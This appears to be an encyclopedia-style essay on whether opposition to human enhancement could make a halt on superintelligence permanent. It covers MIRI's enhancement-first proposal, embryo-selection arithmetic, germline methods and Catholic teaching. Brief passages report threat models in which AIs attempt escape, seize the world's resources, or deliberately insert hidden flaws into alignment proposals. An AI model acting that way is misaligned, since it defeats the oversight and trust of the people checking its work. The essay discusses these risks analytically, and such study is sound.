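# Opposition to human enhancement within the movement to halt superintelligence

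## The halt, the enhancement route and its opponents

The movement to halt superintelligence is a loose alliance of scientists, clergy, politicians and campaigners who want governments to forbid the development of AI that outperforms all humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Its members agree on little else, and one of their disagreements is over human enhancement. Some prominent advocates of a halt hope that biotechnology will one day produce people intelligent enough to build superintelligence safely, which would allow the halt to end. Many of their religious and humanist allies would like to prevent this, because they come from traditions that regard such changes to human beings as wrong or dangerous.

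### The halt and its exit condition

In this debate, a halt is an enforced stop to the development of superintelligence, whether temporary or permanent. Its exit condition is what must be true before the stop may end. The best-known proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The signatories call for a prohibition with two exit conditions: scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it. By July 2026 the institute counted 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

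The list of names is unusually mixed. Modern Diplomacy's *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development* (2025) describes an alliance between populist conservatives and AI ethicists. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Chase Hardin, 2026), the institute's own account of the launch, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton beside the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti.

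Whether scientists could reach the consensus that the statement demands depends largely on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its builders intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believe that alignment is solvable but that nobody is close to solving it. They argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that present-day researchers cannot even reliably tell when they have solved it. They favour stopping AI development and then making some humans intelligent enough to solve alignment. The stricter view, that superintelligence should wait until this has happened, is here called the enhancement-first condition.

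The institute's statement contains no such condition. It does not specify how scientists would reach consensus, so a signatory may expect consensus to come from ordinary research, better institutions or smarter humans, or may not expect it at all.

### "Not yet" and "never"

The phrase "not lifted before" sets only a minimum, so nobody is obliged to end the prohibition once both conditions hold. People who want superintelligence later and people who never want it can therefore sign the same statement in good faith.

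Some signatories clearly want to delay superintelligence, not ban it permanently. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, told the institute that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. Bengio spoke of what scientists must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the text the same way, as his title shows, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

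Others come much closer to "never". The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and held that humans could, by definition, neither understand nor control it. If so, no amount of research could satisfy the first exit condition. Moore, whose remarks Hardin also reproduces, called creating superintelligent machines immoral, completely unnecessary and dangerous. A convincing demonstration of safety would answer only the charge of danger. Still, neither man explicitly asked for a permanent prohibition, and Moore objected to machines "that nobody knows how to control", so he might change his mind if somebody learned how.

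Between these positions is the de facto permanent ban, which is temporary on paper but never ends because nobody meets its exit condition. A person can support one by accident if they sincerely want a temporary ban but oppose human enhancement, the only thing that could end it. The enhancement dispute matters to the movement mainly for this reason.

### What counts as enhancement

In ordinary speech, "enhancement" means any improvement, but bioethicists use the word more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised 2025), the standard meaning covers biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health. An allergy sufferer who takes a steroid to breathe normally is therefore receiving treatment. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Therapy vs. Enhancement* quotes a similar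 definition from the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, in which therapy aims to return people with known diseases or impairments to a normal state of health, while enhancement alters the "normal" workings of body and mind.

Under this definition, an intervention's purpose determines whether it is treatment or enhancement. The encyclopedia's example is an operation that strengthens the ankle, which is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races, though the surgeon may do much the same thing in both cases. Almost any developer of an enhancing technique can therefore point to some medical use that justifies the research. Preventive medicine blurs the boundary further. A vaccine strengthens a healthy body against a disease it does not have, yet most people accept vaccination as ordinary medicine. Anyone who wants to forbid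 enhancement but not medicine must therefore regulate what techniques are used for, which is harder than regulating the techniques themselves.

Three broad techniques might make humans more intelligent. They differ in whether descendants inherit the change and whether the process involves discarding embryos, and both differences matter a great deal to objectors.

**Embryo selection** means choosing among embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by genetic score. A clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A company then uses thousands of small genetic differences to estimate each embryo's likely health or other traits, and the parents choose one. According to a National Public Radio story carried by WAER (2026), Orchid Health calculates only disease risks, while its competitor Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ. Choosing the embryo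 with the highest predicted IQ is a clear example of human enhancement.

Embryo selection does not alter any DNA, so the child has no artificial change to pass on. Selection is also limited because, new mutations aside, even the best embryo can contain only what its two parents supplied. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* illustrates the scale for a different trait, using Herasight's longevity index to score twenty embryos. The healthiest could expect 1.66 additional years of healthy life. The scores may also be less informative than they seem. WYSU (2026) noted in its version of the same radio story that two American professional bodies, one for medical genetics and one for reproductive medicine, hold that the science cannot yet produce reliable estimates.

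Many religious objectors object more strongly to what happens to the embryos that the parents do not choose. Clinics may freeze them, but a couple who rank five embryos to have one child will usually have no use for the rest, and discarding them is common.

**Germline editing** changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos. Suppose a biologist replaces one genetic variant in a newly fertilised egg with a version that studies associate with better memory. Every cell of the resulting child should carry the new version, including those that become eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants can inherit it. Editing can introduce variants that neither parent has, so it avoids the ceiling that limits selection. It also carries physical risks that selection does not, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a daunting obstacle to any heritable enhancement.

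Editing eggs or sperm before fertilisation could in principle avoid discarding embryos. In practice, a cautious clinic would probably edit several embryos, check which carried the intended change without damage elsewhere, and discard the rest. Some futurists want to combine editing with other techniques in what they call a "Gattaca Stack", after a 1997 film about a society of genetic selection. Clinics would grow eggs and sperm in the laboratory, screen and edit the resulting embryos, and bring them to term in artificial wombs.

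**Adult augmentation** raises the abilities of people who are already alive, through drugs, gene therapy or brain implants. Examples range from an everyday drug that sharpens a healthy mathematician's memory to a speculative implant that would let her recall any fact at will. Neither involves an embryo or changes what her children inherit. Many objectors find this the least troubling technique, but it may also be the least powerful. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways of increasing human intelligence, reviewed the candidates in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He expects gene editing in an adult brain to have a much weaker effect than the same edits in an embryo, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active, the periods in which a brain learns most readily have passed, and the editing machinery is difficult to deliver and can damage DNA.

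The embryo techniques have the opposite drawback. Benson-Tilsen notes in *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a list of projects that donors might support, that reproductive genetics can benefit only future children. A halt that waits for a generation of genetically selected researchers must last until those children have been born, grown up and learned the field, which will take at least several decades.

### Bioconservatism and transhumanism

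Someone can object to discarding embryos without objecting to enhancement. Such a person might refuse embryo selection even to prevent a fatal disease, yet have no objection to the mathematician's drug. Opposition to enhancement itself is called bioconservatism, the view that altering human nature by biotechnology is wrong or dangerous enough to justify restrictions or bans. Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits.

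Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from transhumanists such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) contrasts them with bioconservatives. Bostrom writes that transhumanists want enhancement technologies to be widely available, with broad freedom for individuals to use them on themselves and for parents to use them when having children. Bioconservatives fear that these technologies will be dehumanising, and often favour wide bans. He includes the bioethicist Leon Kass, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama and the environmental writer Bill McKibben among them. His summary is serviceable, but the word "debased", which he uses for the condition bioconservatives fear sliding into, makes their case sound more like disgust than argument. Joe Allen, an editor at Bannon's programme *War Room* and a persistent critic of transhumanism, defines it in terms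 fairly close to the transhumanists' own. In an interview reported in Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming*, he calls it the quest "to use science and technology to go beyond the human".

Neither position belongs to the left or the right. In 2002, Christianity Today's *Biotech Backlash* reported that opponents of human cloning ranged from Richard Land of the Southern Baptist Convention to Brent Blackwelder of the environmental group Friends of the Earth. In 2004, Dale Carrico's *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, defined bioconservatism as resistance to genetic, prosthetic or cognitive modification that could come from either religious and cultural conservatism or left-wing environmentalism.

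The political historian Ville Suuronen looks for the intellectual reasons behind this convergence in *What is Bioconservatism?* (2024). He separates two lines of thought. Fukuyama defends a fixed human nature as the foundation of human rights. Hannah Arendt and Jürgen Habermas, neither of whom considered themselves conservatives, defended the conditions under which people can begin new things and meet each other as free equals. Habermas worried that a person whose parents had programmed her inherited features might no longer be able to meet others as a free equal, a concern that does not depend on Fukuyama's view of human nature.

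Transhumanists are also divided. James Hughes complained in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* that until recently most of them had been libertarians who paid little attention to equality, and he proposed an egalitarian version. Enthusiasm for enhancement does not determine a person's view of AI. Bostrom argued in the same 2005 paper that anyone preparing to launch a supposedly friendly superintelligence should first have to make a strong case that doing so was safer than the alternative. This is effectively an exit condition, proposed by a transhumanist two decades before the Future of Life Institute's statement.

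### The permanent-ban argument

The worry that enhancement raises for the movement can be put as a short argument:

Premise 1: The halt will end only if enhancement makes some humans intelligent enough to build superintelligence safely.

Premise 2: Members of the coalition that supports the halt will block that enhancement.

Conclusion: The halt will never end.

The conclusion follows only if both premises are true in a strong sense, and each is open to dispute. Premise 1 requires enhancement to be the *only* way out, but Yudkowsky and Soares call it the most promising of many possible options. They admit that it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they advise humanity to pursue several paths that do not rely on AI. If any other option could produce a safe design and convince scientists of its safety, premise 1 fails.

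For premise 2 to hold, opponents would have to stop every form of enhancement that might suffice, in every country that might attempt it, indefinitely. A thirty-year ban on embryo editing in the United States would delay the plan without defeating it. Signatories who want superintelligence never to exist would also see the outcome described in the conclusion as a success.

Few people have debated this argument directly. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some of their allies dislike the enhancement plan. They propose that everyone who wants to live cooperate first on shutting down frontier AI development, and debate afterwards whether enhancement should be "illegal or subsidized". Postponing the debate makes sense as coalition politics, particularly since they think enhanced researchers would be of no use during an arms race. But it means treating the two questions as separable, which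 contradicts the permanent-ban argument.

Other writers discuss related issues but not what happens to a halt if enhancement never arrives. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) asks whether amplifying human intelligence would increase or decrease the danger from AI, and invites counterarguments that might talk him out of his own work. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, urged a global shutdown of superintelligence before an audience of American conservatives and warned them against the "transhumanist values" of the AI industry. The text he published, *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), does not discuss enhanced humans as a possible way out of the shutdown. The subject is marginal even among effective altruists, who discuss the dangers of AI at length. According to *New cause area*, a post on their main forum, a search there for the usual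 terms for human intelligence amplification returns only a handful of results.

Most claims about how the movement's religious and humanist members would respond are therefore inferred from their teachings on other subjects. For example, a church that condemns discarding embryos would presumably oppose an exit plan that relied on embryo selection, but its leaders may never have considered the plan.

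## The case for making humans smarter before building superintelligence

The best-known argument for enhancing humans before building superintelligence appears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They believe that present-day researchers cannot solve alignment, but they must also show that AI could not solve it instead and that smarter humans could be trusted with it. Whether anyone could produce such people is a separate question that depends mostly on genetics, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are not experts in the relevant biology.

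### Why alignment may be too hard for present researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment research to alchemy to explain why researchers cannot yet tell whether they have solved alignment. An alchemist who believed he could turn lead into gold was in a different state of knowledge from a nuclear physicist who actually could. He might in principle have noticed the difference, but alchemists reliably fooled themselves.

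Failed experiments eventually correct this kind of overconfidence in most sciences. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares explains why this may not work for alignment. He accepts that researchers can learn a great deal from weak AIs, whose attempts to escape fail. But at some point researchers must try their method on an AI that could take control of the world's resources, and if the method fails then, nobody can try again. He thinks humanity would solve the problem if it had three retries.

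Somebody therefore has to get the right answer from very little evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Einstein, who worked out general relativity long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. They hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it would. Such people could still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident about unfamiliar problems.

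Other people who worry about AI dispute this part of the argument. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty about it. A reader's reply to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update is more relevant to enhancement. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists also looked stuck because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, which Einstein later abandoned.

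Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as an example of the rare ability that alignment requires, while their critic sees him as an unenhanced human who made sudden progress on a problem that had defeated everyone else. The history the critic describes is a good reason to think ordinary humans might find a solution. It is a weaker reason to think they could recognise one without testing it, because physicists who backed the wrong theory could wait for better evidence.

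### Why not give the problem to AI

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers who find alignment too difficult can't safely build an AI to do the research for them, because an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best humans would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous. Developers also can't train a narrow system that is good only at alignment, because they have no supply of correct answers to train it on.

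Developers would also struggle to check an AI's work. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes developers who ask an AI for a new proposal whenever they find a flaw in the last one. Eventually they will receive a proposal too complicated for them to fault, but it may still be flawed. If they instead catch the AI inserting flaws deliberately, they will know that they cannot trust it, but not how to make it stop.

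In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is much more hopeful. He thinks people should try "extremely hard" to use AI labour to improve civilisation's ability to handle the alignment problem. This depends on whether an AI can be useful enough to help but too weak to threaten anyone, and whether humans can check a solution that they could not have found. If Carlsmith is right about both, the first premise of the permanent-ban argument is false, because a halt could end without any enhancement. However, a strict halt might also forbid the AIs he would want to use.

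### Why enhanced humans might be trustworthy

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a human clever enough to solve alignment would not pose the same danger as an AI that clever, because humans come "pre-aligned". The cleverest people alive have much the same social motives as everyone else. A modestly enhanced person would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as other people, whereas an AI could be trained to sound human without having either.

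This argument is about brains and does not depend on the idea that greater intelligence makes people good. MIRI's founders avoid that idea because of the organisation's own history. Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he believed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later concluded that this was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003.

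The argument is strongest for small enhancements, because everyone has met people somewhat cleverer than themselves but nobody has met a person two steps beyond von Neumann. Yudkowsky and Soares call their proposal modest because the enhanced researchers would remain far below superintelligence, but the researchers would still be outside the range in which anybody has observed human motives. Ordinary human failings would also matter more. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that worrying about a power grab is "entirely reasonable", but they expect the problem to be tractable if the researchers are visibly altruistic to start with, are enhanced slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

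Those safeguards suit adults better than embryos. An institution can choose a volunteer with a long record of kindness, enhance her a little and observe the effects. It cannot observe the character of an embryo, and the genetic change occurs all at once. It could still wait until the children had grown up and employ only the altruistic ones, but this would work only if the others did not start projects of their own.

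### Stopping first, and starting again

Enhancement is far too slow to help anyone win a race, since even enhanced researchers would need years or decades to do the work. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the plan offers no protection against dying in 2028 or 2032, and that enhanced researchers could not build an aligned superintelligence within six years while the rest of the industry was building an unaligned one. The halt could still allow some useful AI. The supplement suggests that systems restricted to biotechnology might speed up enhancement, and Soares told Bateman that stopping the race doesn't have to mean giving up narrow medical AI.

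Yudkowsky and Soares present enhancement as only one of several options. They are confident that it deserves much more investment than it receives, but about little else. Their book is even vaguer, according to a review in Astral Codex Ten, which says they expect the halt to last decades and only "weakly suggest" using the time to enhance researchers.

MIRI's 2024 update attributed a firmer view to both men. According to a footnote, they believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability" and should pursue enhancement first, for example by uploading (running a copy of a human mind on a computer). This is almost exactly the enhancement-first condition. It was not the settled view of the whole institute, since colleagues had different levels of hope about alignment research, according to the same footnote.

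MIRI wants humanity to end the halt and build smarter-than-human AI, but only after learning how to make it safe. MIRI (2024), its communications strategy from May of that year, says it would be "tragic" if such AI never existed, because so much potential would be wasted. The January update likewise calls the permanent absence of superintelligence an "enormous tragedy". In MIRI's view, then, a de facto permanent ban would be a serious loss, though presumably a smaller one than extinction.

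The update also favours enhancement because regulators may be unable to tell when it has become safe to resume AI development. Soares therefore proposed that researchers stop trying to build general AI from scratch and work on enhancement or on emulating human brains, where he expected the risks to be much lower and success easier to recognise. It is probably easier for an official to judge whether an enhanced adult is healthy and can solve difficult problems than to judge a theory of alignment. But once the enhanced researchers announced that they had solved alignment, she would face the original difficulty of deciding whether to believe such a claim.

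### What embryo selection could add

Parents can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted IQ, so this is the easiest technique to assess. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is:

**Gain in IQ points = E[max of n] × r × 15/√2**

Here *n* is the number of embryos available. *E[max of n]* is the average of the highest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It gives the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo's score typically exceeds the family average. *r* is the correlation between the genetic score and IQ, counting only the influence of the child's own genes. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ tests, in points. The √2 accounts for the resemblance between embryos from the same couple. Only half of the genetic variance in a population lies within families, so the standard deviation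 among siblings is the population's divided by √2, or about 71 per cent of it.

The formula assumes that genetic scores follow a normal distribution, that the parents are no more alike genetically than a random couple, and that the score works as well for this family as for the people scientists tested it on. It also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. Failed transfers reduce the gain, since the couple must then use their second or third choice.

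Suppose a couple has ten embryos and *r* is 0.3. The best of ten draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 15/√2 is about 10.6. The expected gain over choosing an embryo at random is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 4.9 IQ points.

A commercial genetic score published in 2026 does better. Its developers compared siblings, because the genetic differences between children of the same parents arise by chance. Among 4,642 pairs in the UK Biobank, a British health database, the within-family association between genetic score and test result was about 0.36. The test lasted only a few minutes, so it measured intelligence noisily. After correcting for this noise and adding 736 pairs of American children, the developers estimated an association of about 0.45 with underlying general ability. At that *r*, selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos gives an expected gain of 7.3 IQ points.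 The uncorrected British figure gives 5.8.

| Embryos | E[max of n] | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.45 | Gain if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 26.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.3 | 15.5 | 34.4 |

The last column assumes a genetic score that predicts IQ perfectly, which is impossible because upbringing, illness and luck also affect IQ. Even with such a score, selecting from ten embryos would add only about 16 points. Each additional embryo helps less, so going from ten to a thousand only roughly doubles the gain.

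### Geneticists' objections

The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by a statistical geneticist, argues that such selection is not very effective for cognitive traits. He simulated 100,000 families and found that selecting from ten embryos added about 6 IQ points. He intended this as an upper limit, since he assumed an ideal score that explained 14 per cent of the variation in IQ within families. The scores then available explained only 4.9 per cent and, by the formula above, would have added about 3.6 points.

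The newer score appears to exceed his limit mostly because its developers corrected for noise in the test. Before correction, it explains just under 13 per cent of the variation, below his ceiling of 14 per cent. If his figure came from equally noisy tests, the same correction would raise his limit to nearly 8 points. So the two sides agree fairly closely about the size of the effect. Advocates can reasonably reply that parents care about a child's ability, not her score on one short test, but the corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimate of the noise.

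The geneticist also points out that ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number, and that a person's IQ score changes by an average of 8 points when they retake the test within a month. The comparison with retesting is slightly misleading, because random variation between sittings averages out over many children, whereas the gain from selection does not. A single couple would find the gain hard to notice, but if a whole population gained 7.3 points and its spread stayed the same, it would contain about seven times as many people with an IQ above 160.

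A more fundamental objection is that genetic scores can reflect upbringing instead of the effects of genes. Parents provide homes, schools and money as well as genes, so a variant common in prosperous families will correlate with IQ even if it does nothing in the brain. Astral Codex Ten describes how some early studies made this mistake, which is especially serious for a company that compares embryos from the same family. Comparing siblings largely avoids this problem, because they share a home. The new score kept about 88 per cent of its strength in the British siblings.

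Some of the underlying genetics is still puzzling. The Infinitesimal discusses an analysis by Young and colleagues in which the direct effects of genes on IQ had a correlation of about −0.59 with the effects associated with the same genes in the parents. Taken literally, this means a variant that helps a child would tend to harm her when her parents carry it. The geneticist instead suspects confounding that nobody yet understands, and thinks it could distort the scores across generations. Good results from siblings make this less worrying for a first generation of selected children, but they do not explain the correlation.

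The new score has two further weaknesses. Its developers keep the method secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot reproduce the exact figure. The developers do report that a predictor built from public data supports the same conclusions. The score also works less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the mainly European samples. In African Americans it retained 66 per cent of its effect. If the same proportion holds within families, the gain from ten embryos falls to about 4.8 points.

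### The distance to the goal

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Benson-Tilsen sets a target in IQ points. In his overview of amplification methods, he calls for many people seven standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion would reach this level naturally. He does not want to go higher because he thinks greater changes would add unnecessary risk.

Ordinary embryo selection would give the children of average parents only 7 of the required 105 points, leaving them 98 short. Even a couple whose children would average 160 without selection would still be almost 40 points short with it. Applying the technique to everyone would not help much either. If all eight billion people in a population gained 7.3 points, and IQ followed a normal distribution even at this extreme, the expected number of people at Benson-Tilsen's level would be about 0.3.

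These figures also assume that IQ is the right thing to increase. The supplement's hopes depend mainly on people being unusually honest with themselves and judging their own ideas accurately. The thirteen quick questions put to British volunteers measure neither trait. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ "a very imperfect but measurable and sufficient proxy" for problem-solving ability. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* he adds that he also cares about wisdom, empathy and sanity, but that IQ is much easier to measure and hence to increase. If these other traits do not rise with IQ, enhancement could produce people who pursue mistaken ideas faster.

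### Stronger methods and what blocks them

Selection would have a larger effect if it were repeated many times before anyone is born. A proposed technique called iterated meiotic selection would do this with cultured cells. A laboratory would make the cells undergo meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, which shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes into one new set. It would then read the DNA of the resulting cells, combine the best of them and begin again. Each round would resemble a generation of selective breeding.

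Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could raise the genetic score by more than ten standard deviations, and that it would very roughly cost $100,000 and take a few months' work. IQ would rise by less, because the score predicts it imperfectly. He used an older score that explained just over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, which implies a correlation of slightly more than one third. At that correlation, raising the score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. At the newer correlation of 0.45, IQ would rise by 68 points.

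Neither is enough to bring the child of average parents to an IQ of 205. That would take an increase of nearly 16 standard deviations in the score, or fewer if the parents were exceptional. It would also require the relationship between score and IQ to stay linear far beyond any genome scientists have studied, and nobody can check in advance whether it would.

The alternative is extensive germline editing. Thousands of variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. If each edit added a third of an IQ point, an increase of 105 points would require 315 edits in a single cell. Editing also requires more precise knowledge of which variants affect intelligence than selection does. A clinic choosing between embryos can rely on a marker that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with a variant that does, whereas editing that marker would have no effect. Each edit also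 adds to the risk of accidental DNA damage.

Both methods face another obstacle, which Benson-Tilsen considers the main one. DNA carries chemical marks, called the epigenome, that help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm acquire special patterns of marks as they develop, and an embryo needs these patterns to grow normally. A cell that has spent months in a laboratory may have an excellent genome and still be unable to become a healthy baby. Scientists do not fully understand which marks are necessary or how to restore them. One possible solution is to assemble the desired genome from chromosomes taken from natural eggs and sperm, which already carry the right marks.

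Benson-Tilsen is much more confident about germline engineering than Yudkowsky and Soares are, writing that "this is the way that will work". But he regards two of its four main tasks as open problems, which is a reason for caution. Those problems remained in 2026, when he listed reproductive epigenetics and chromosome engineering among the areas in which he hoped to find projects worth funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grant round he was advising, planned to distribute $2–4 million across all kinds of human enhancement. The slow progress may therefore partly reflect how few people are working on it.

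Even a working method might have harmful side effects. Benson-Tilsen discusses Algernon's law, the principle that if evolution could easily have made humans more intelligent but did not, the change probably had some disadvantage for survival or reproduction. He replies that some of these disadvantages no longer matter. A brain that used more energy might have caused starvation in the past, but most people can now eat more. Siblings with higher genetic scores also tend to report slightly better health and less neuroticism, which is somewhat reassuring. However, this evidence comes from people within the normal range, so it cannot rule out harm at ten or sixteen standard deviations.

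### Waiting for the children to grow up

Suppose, for illustration, that scientists needed ten years to make one of the stronger methods safe. The first children would need perhaps another twenty-five years to grow up and learn the field, and might then spend fifteen years on alignment, so the halt would have to last fifty years. Repeated selection in the laboratory would add only months, whereas selecting embryos over several human generations would add decades for each generation.

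One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview, who had researched enhancement for several years before moving to AI alignment, replied that germline engineering could achieve a great deal over multiple generations, but that there was nowhere near enough time for even one. This is a strong objection if AI development continues. If a halt succeeds, the time available depends on how long governments can enforce it, and a plan that needs fifty years could fail if any government loses patience before then.

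Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this. In the discussion of the grant round, he was asked whether he expected AI to arrive slowly or was hoping for a pause. He answered "Both" and said a pause was important. He would welcome a faster approach than reproductive genetics but does not see one that is likely to work. He also expects alignment to be extremely difficult even with more brainpower, which would improve humanity's chances but not necessarily make them high.

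### Augmenting adults

Augmenting adults would avoid the wait for embryos to grow up. A researcher who already understood alignment could receive a treatment and return to work, and unlike an embryo, she could consent to it. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that gene editing in adult brains could add at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

Adult editing is expected to produce smaller gains than germline methods, but the people edited could start from a much higher level. About one person in 30,000 is at least four standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 250,000 people worldwide. If one of them gained another three standard deviations, they would reach Benson-Tilsen's target. Adult editing could therefore be enough in principle. It would also fit the safeguards that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because an institution could choose people of known character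 and enhance them gradually.

Nobody knows how to make adults smarter by editing their genes. An embryologist can edit one cell and let it divide, but an adult brain contains tens of billions of neurons, and the editing machinery would have to reach a large share of them. By 2026 Benson-Tilsen doubted that editing adult brains would have large effects even if somebody solved this problem.

Benson-Tilsen notes that existing brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and thinks that linking distant regions of the brain well enough to improve problem-solving would probably require more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from. Linking two people's brains might require far fewer connections, but he is unsure that it would make either person better at philosophy.

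*Why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues that milder treatments may not be an easier first step, because the hard part is finding good reason to believe that a method increases general intelligence at all. Once researchers have that, they can probably develop the method into a strong one. A pill that keeps a tired mathematician awake is useful, but it does not help her solve problems she cannot solve when rested.

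Uploading, which MIRI's update gave as an example of enhancement, could in theory raise intelligence much more than any of these. An emulated brain would not have to fit inside a skull, and it could run faster or in many copies. Benson-Tilsen considers it too dangerous for the same reasons. A flawed emulation might have distorted values, and partial success might teach engineers how to build the AI that the halt is meant to prevent.

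## Religious objections to enhancement

A Catholic who condemns choosing embryos by predicted IQ might object to the fate of the unused embryos, to conception in a laboratory, or to trying to make a child more intelligent. People often conflate these objections because embryo selection raises all three. Other techniques do not raise all three. A technique that raised none of them would give supporters of a halt a way to end the halt that their religious allies could accept.

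One can separate the objections by removing the disputed features of embryo selection one at a time. If a clinic edited the DNA of a single egg, fertilised it and transferred the resulting embryo to the mother, it would discard no embryos, but conception would still happen outside the body. If doctors could instead edit sperm-producing cells inside the father's body, and the couple then conceived in the usual way, anyone who still objected would have to object to the risks of the procedure or to enhancement itself. An adult who takes a drug to sharpen her memory raises fewer difficulties still, because she consents to the change and her children do not inherit it.

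| Technique | Does it destroy or discard embryos? | Does conception happen outside the body? | Does it raise the objection to enhancement itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection for IQ | Yes, in ordinary practice | Yes | Yes |
| Editing several embryos and keeping the best | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editing one egg and making one embryo | No | Yes | Yes |
| Editing sperm-producing cells inside the father | No | No | Yes |
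| Drug, gene therapy or implant for an adult | Not usually | No | Depends on the tradition and the treatment |

The last row includes "not usually" because a treatment for adults can still depend on embryos. If a company repaired or extended a brain with neurons grown from embryonic stem cells, someone would normally have destroyed an embryo to obtain those cells.

### Embryos and conception in Catholic teaching

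The Catholic Church has unusually detailed teaching on these subjects. Its main text on reproductive technology is *Dignitas Personae* (2008), an instruction from the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, then the Vatican's doctrinal office. The Congregation holds that people owe a newly fertilised egg the respect they owe any person, because it sees human development as continuous, with no later point at which a being of lesser value becomes one of full value.

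The Congregation therefore considers choosing between embryos a form of abortion. It says so in discussing preimplantation diagnosis, the genetic testing of embryos before transfer. This includes rejecting embryos for "other qualities that are not wanted" as well as for disease, and a low predicted IQ would plainly be such a quality. The Congregation also considers the reply that couples who conceive naturally lose embryos too. It accepts that clinics do not intend every loss, but answers that many are "foreseen and willed".

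The Congregation also rejects freezing the remaining embryos, which a clinic might do to avoid the charge, because many do not survive freezing and thawing, and the rest are stored indefinitely and may never be implanted. It does not allow infertile couples to receive frozen embryos as a treatment. It even has doubts about "prenatal adoption", in which a woman carries an abandoned embryo solely to save its life, though it praises the intention.

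The objection to conception outside the body would apply even if every embryo survived. According to the Congregation, a child should be the fruit of sexual intercourse between husband and wife. Doctors may help that act to succeed, for example by giving hormones or unblocking the fallopian tubes, but they may not replace it. The Congregation says it does not reject techniques merely for being artificial. It objects to in vitro fertilisation because the procedure puts a child's origin in the power of doctors and biologists, and in its view such domination is contrary to the equality that parents and children ought to share. Habermas had a similar worry about children whose parents program their genes, but the Congregation's objection also covers children whose genes nobody chose.

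Better technology could overcome much of the first objection. Iterated meiotic selection, the proposed method of breeding cells in the laboratory, would select among cultured cells and might need to produce only one embryo per child. If the cultured cells were clearly not embryos, the method would destroy nobody by the Congregation's standards. If their status were doubtful, the Congregation would probably still object, since it cites an earlier papal teaching that the "mere probability" of killing a human person is enough to forbid an act. The second objection would remain in either case, because a technician would still have to create the final embryo in a dish.

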